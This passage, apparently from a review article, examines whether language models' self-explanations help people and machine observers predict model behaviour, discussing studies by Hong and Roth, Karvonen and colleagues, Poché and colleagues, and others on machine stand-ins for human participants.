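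Chen and colleagues argue that a model's users and developers should decide which cases matter to them. A patient who wonders whether losing weight would change her predicted risk of diabetes needs cases that differ in weight, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs cases that differ in race or sex. An explanation that passes the test on the patient's cases could therefore fail it on the regulator's.

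## People and machines reading the same explanations

Most tests of language models' self-explanations use another language model as the observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave GPT-4's explanations to 28 people and two language models, so their results can be used to check whether people learn as much from an explanation as machine observers appear to.

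### Twenty-eight people predict GPT-4

Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation visible. They were told to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and that they are awards, not targets. The follow-up question was whether they could replace the pins if somebody modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real ones. The first reason suggests that the modification would change GPT-4's answer, but the second reason still applies, so a reader could defend either prediction.

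Hong and Roth produced the follow-up questions in seven ways. The table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word of degree, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses a condition, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
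| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The normalized gain is 0.020 / 0.386, or about 0.05, so the explanations removed about 5% of people's mistakes. The machine observers in Mayne and colleagues' tests had gains of 11% to 37%, though on different tasks. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, which is about two thirds of the distance to the top of the scale.

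The gain in accuracy may not be real. With 100 questions of each type, it amounts to about 14 more correct guesses out of 700. If the guesses with and without explanations had come from separate groups, chance alone would produce a difference this large more than 40% of the time. The same people answered the same questions twice, which makes small gains easier to detect. But no group answered twice without an explanation, so some of the gain could come from a second look at the question.

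The participants were also all student volunteers. Most used language models frequently, and only two knew explainable AI in depth. They predicted how a single model from 2023 would answer follow-ups to just 50 starter questions. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the sample is too small to detect small effects reliably or to represent people with other levels of expertise. The rise in confidence is much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

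### What participants did with the explanations

The participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether American students can count on lunch at school.

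Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's next answer. One participant wrote that the explanation "already compares mail carriers to more dangerous jobs" and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. In cases like this, people used simpler reasoning to make a correct first guess, then gave it up because a detail sounded relevant.

Explanations often failed to help when the follow-up changed a condition. GPT-4 had explained one answer with "if all conditions align", and a participant could not tell whether the answer would stay the same if one of those conditions changed. GPT-4's reasons for rejecting the Oscars have the same weakness, because they list several obstacles without indicating which would be enough for a "no". This may partly explain why people did worse than a coin toss on such questions even with explanations.

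Some explanations added little because the follow-up was nearly the same as the first question and people already expected the same answer. Hong and Roth chose these examples to illustrate patterns, so they don't show how common each pattern was.

### Machines that could decline to answer

The two machine observers, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, predicted the answers of three models, including GPT-4. On average, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, GPT-4.1's by about 15, and people's by 2.

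However, people had to guess every time, while the machine observers could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. The table shows averages of the appendix's results for GPT-4's explanations.

| | Weaker, without explanation | Weaker, with | Stronger, without | Stronger, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 53% | 84% | 65% | 82% |
| Correct when it attempted an answer | 84% | 86% | 84% | 87% |
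| Correct out of all questions | 44% | 74% | 55% | 72% |

(The averages are approximate because some rows in the appendix are inconsistent. In one, the weaker observer gets more questions right than it attempted.)

Most of the machines' gain came from attempting more questions. If the weaker observer had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 67% to 82%, a gain of 15 points instead of 30. The stronger observer would have gained about 9 points. If both had been as accurate on the questions they declined as on the ones they attempted, they would have gained 2 or 3 points, much like people. A fair estimate of the gain probably lies between these extremes, so the study does not establish that machines learn far more from explanations than people do.

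The problem nearly disappears when the follow-up question adds background facts. The stronger observer attempted about 96% of these questions even without an explanation. With an explanation, its accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 points, although it had failed to answer nearly a fifth of the questions correctly without one.

Hong and Roth also compared the machines' predictions with people's. The weaker observer matched people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, and the stronger one about 57% in both conditions. Agreement would be about this high even if the machines' mistakes were unrelated to people's. If people are right 63% of the time and a machine is right 86% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, they will agree on 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.14 = 59% of yes-or-no questions. The agreement is therefore no evidence that the machines found the same questions difficult as people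 did.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody expected

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of odd model behaviour. They found this behaviour by running models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator language model read the responses and flagged anything unexpected. It then edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

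A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such results into claims for an observer to judge. One claim was that renaming the two parameters would change Gemma's description of the range. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were also plausible, because each came from an idea the investigator had thought worth testing.

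Five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged claims about two Qwen models, once from the conversation alone and once with the Qwen model's own explanation of its behaviour. The explanations did not help any of the observers.

The researchers then trained the Qwen models on the investigator's reports, which listed the causes of each behaviour and the experiments supporting them. After this training, the models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the explanations being specific, confident and often wrong.

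A separate test supports that account. The models judged whether somebody in a story had behaved badly, after a user gave an opinion. The smaller trained model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it made little or no difference. It had learned to give this kind of explanation, but not to tell when it was true. The larger model did better, giving the explanation in 61% of the first group of cases and 31% of the second.

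An explanation that is right more often than chance can make a good observer less accurate. Suppose explanations point to the correct answer 70% of the time and observers always follow them. An observer who would be right 60% of the time alone gains 10 percentage points, while one who would be right 80% of the time loses 10. To avoid the loss, the stronger observer would have to recognise which explanations to ignore.

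Observers also differed in how they handled evidence from inside a model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a network's internal activity into a readable form, and none improved predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.65 with the tool that describes the activity in sentences, while the AUCs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed.

### Why explanations helped on one set of tasks and not the other

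Mayne and colleagues found that untrained models' explanations did help machine observers. Their tasks differed from Karvonen and colleagues' in several ways.

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Mostly classified short records, such as a patient's | Responded to open-ended requests |
| How the researchers chose the cases | From fixed datasets, whether or not the answer was surprising | By looking for unexpected behaviour |
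| What changed | Usually one or two features of the record | Part of the prompt that might have caused the behaviour |
| What the observer predicted | The model's next answer | Whether the edit would change the behaviour |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the difference in results, but they did not test which aspect of the tasks matters. It may plausibly be the selection of unexpected behaviour. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, another model's explanation provided most of the gain, so much of the benefit came from sensible reasoning about the subject. Such reasoning is less useful when the investigator has chosen a behaviour because it doesn't make sense. For example, a sensible account of the code would not mention that renaming a parameter could correct Gemma's arithmetic.

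An engineer investigating a strange failure is in much the same position as Karvonen and colleagues' observers, so they have little reason to rely on the model's own account. The engineer can also edit the prompt and run the model again, which an affected person often can't do.

### The case for machine stand-ins

The main argument for replacing people with language models is cost. Mayne and colleagues' main experiment used about 1.26 million predictions. At one a minute, these would take people 21,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work by one person. *ConSim* (2025), which introduced an automated test of simulatability, argues that machine observers can approximate studies with people, though not replace them, and can show which human studies are worth paying for.

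There is some evidence that language models can approximate human participants in studies of explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 language models take the place of participants in adapted versions of five earlier studies. The models' rankings of the alternatives had an average correlation of 0.65 with the people's rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

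That figure calls for some caution because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three items is exactly right one time in six. The results were also uncertain for the only study of professionals, in which 70 healthcare workers used explanations to improve a model. Only 5 of the 14 language models clearly agreed with the professionals' ranking.

Kenny and colleagues compare a machine observer to an inaccurate thermometer. Two inaccurate thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if the difference between their errors is smaller than the difference in temperature. By the same reasoning, machine observers are more reliable stand-ins for people when one explanation helps people much more than another. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped both people and the weaker machine observer, but the machine's gain was fifteen times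 as large as people's slight gain.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judgements of political headlines. Language models could reproduce the existence and direction of an effect, but not reliably its size or how much it varied between groups. A researcher needs to know how much effects vary between groups to decide whether a model is transparent to one stakeholder and not to another.

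### Observers who already know the answer

A machine observer may also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how smaller models would classify texts such as film reviews or short biographies. The smaller model was wrong in half of the test cases, so an observer that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, observers given only the task and the category names scored above 70%. They could apparently predict many of the smaller model's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions.

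Explanations changed few of the observers' predictions. For one set of biographies, one method associated the label "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another identified "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against that label. The observer scored 71.2% with either method's explanations. Explicitly telling observers to simulate the other model generally lowered their scores.

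*ConSim* replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1" to keep observers from relying on their own knowledge. Poché and colleagues later showed that this rewards explanations for revealing the names. They invented an explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It beat every real method, even though a person who read it would learn nothing about how the model classifies texts.

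These observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, explanations changed the strongest observers' predictions but did not improve them. Poché and colleagues recommend using several observers, unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and more of the cases that the model gets wrong. When Hong and Roth repeated part of their later study of encyclopedia passages with a second observer, Llama's step-by-step reasoning added 17.9 points instead of 24.0 but remained the most helpful type of explanation.

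### Giving a machine less knowledge

To represent stakeholders, machine observers would also have to differ in what they know. The obvious method is to tell a language model to play a role. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had one model rate explanations as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.69. But the ratings measured how good the explanations seemed, not whether an end user could predict anything after reading them. In Hong and Roth's study, people's confidence showed how much the two can differ.

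Models are poor at pretending to know less than they do. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six language models to take reading tests as a typical Norwegian 10- or 11-year-old. Real pupils answered about 69% of the questions correctly, but every model answered more than 95% correctly, even though the instructions mentioned that the pupil might make mistakes. More capable models were even less realistic. The gap narrowed when the researchers limited how many points a model could note from the text and made it answer from those notes.

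Knowledge can affect a model's answers even when the model denies having it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told models to play people who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. When asked, the models consistently denied knowing them. Yet on a seven-point scale, they rated the real items with a favourable record 0.32 points higher than invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a real food supplement. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models playing novices also failed to reason like them, producing smooth, consistent reasoning without a real beginner's hesitation and partial understanding.

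None of these studies gave machine observers different background knowledge and then measured how well they predicted another model. Withholding facts from the observers would probably work better than assigning them roles, at least for facts that no model could have learned in training. A language model that has the clinic's three-item score, but not the staff's rule about same-day cancellations, might well make the statistician's mistake about Ana. Researchers could use such observers to find out cheaply which local facts an explanation must include.

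They could not remove a model's knowledge of medicine in the same way. A language model standing in for a lay person would still know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. This is a problem for studies that compare doctors with lay people, where stand-ins are especially tempting because doctors are hard to recruit.
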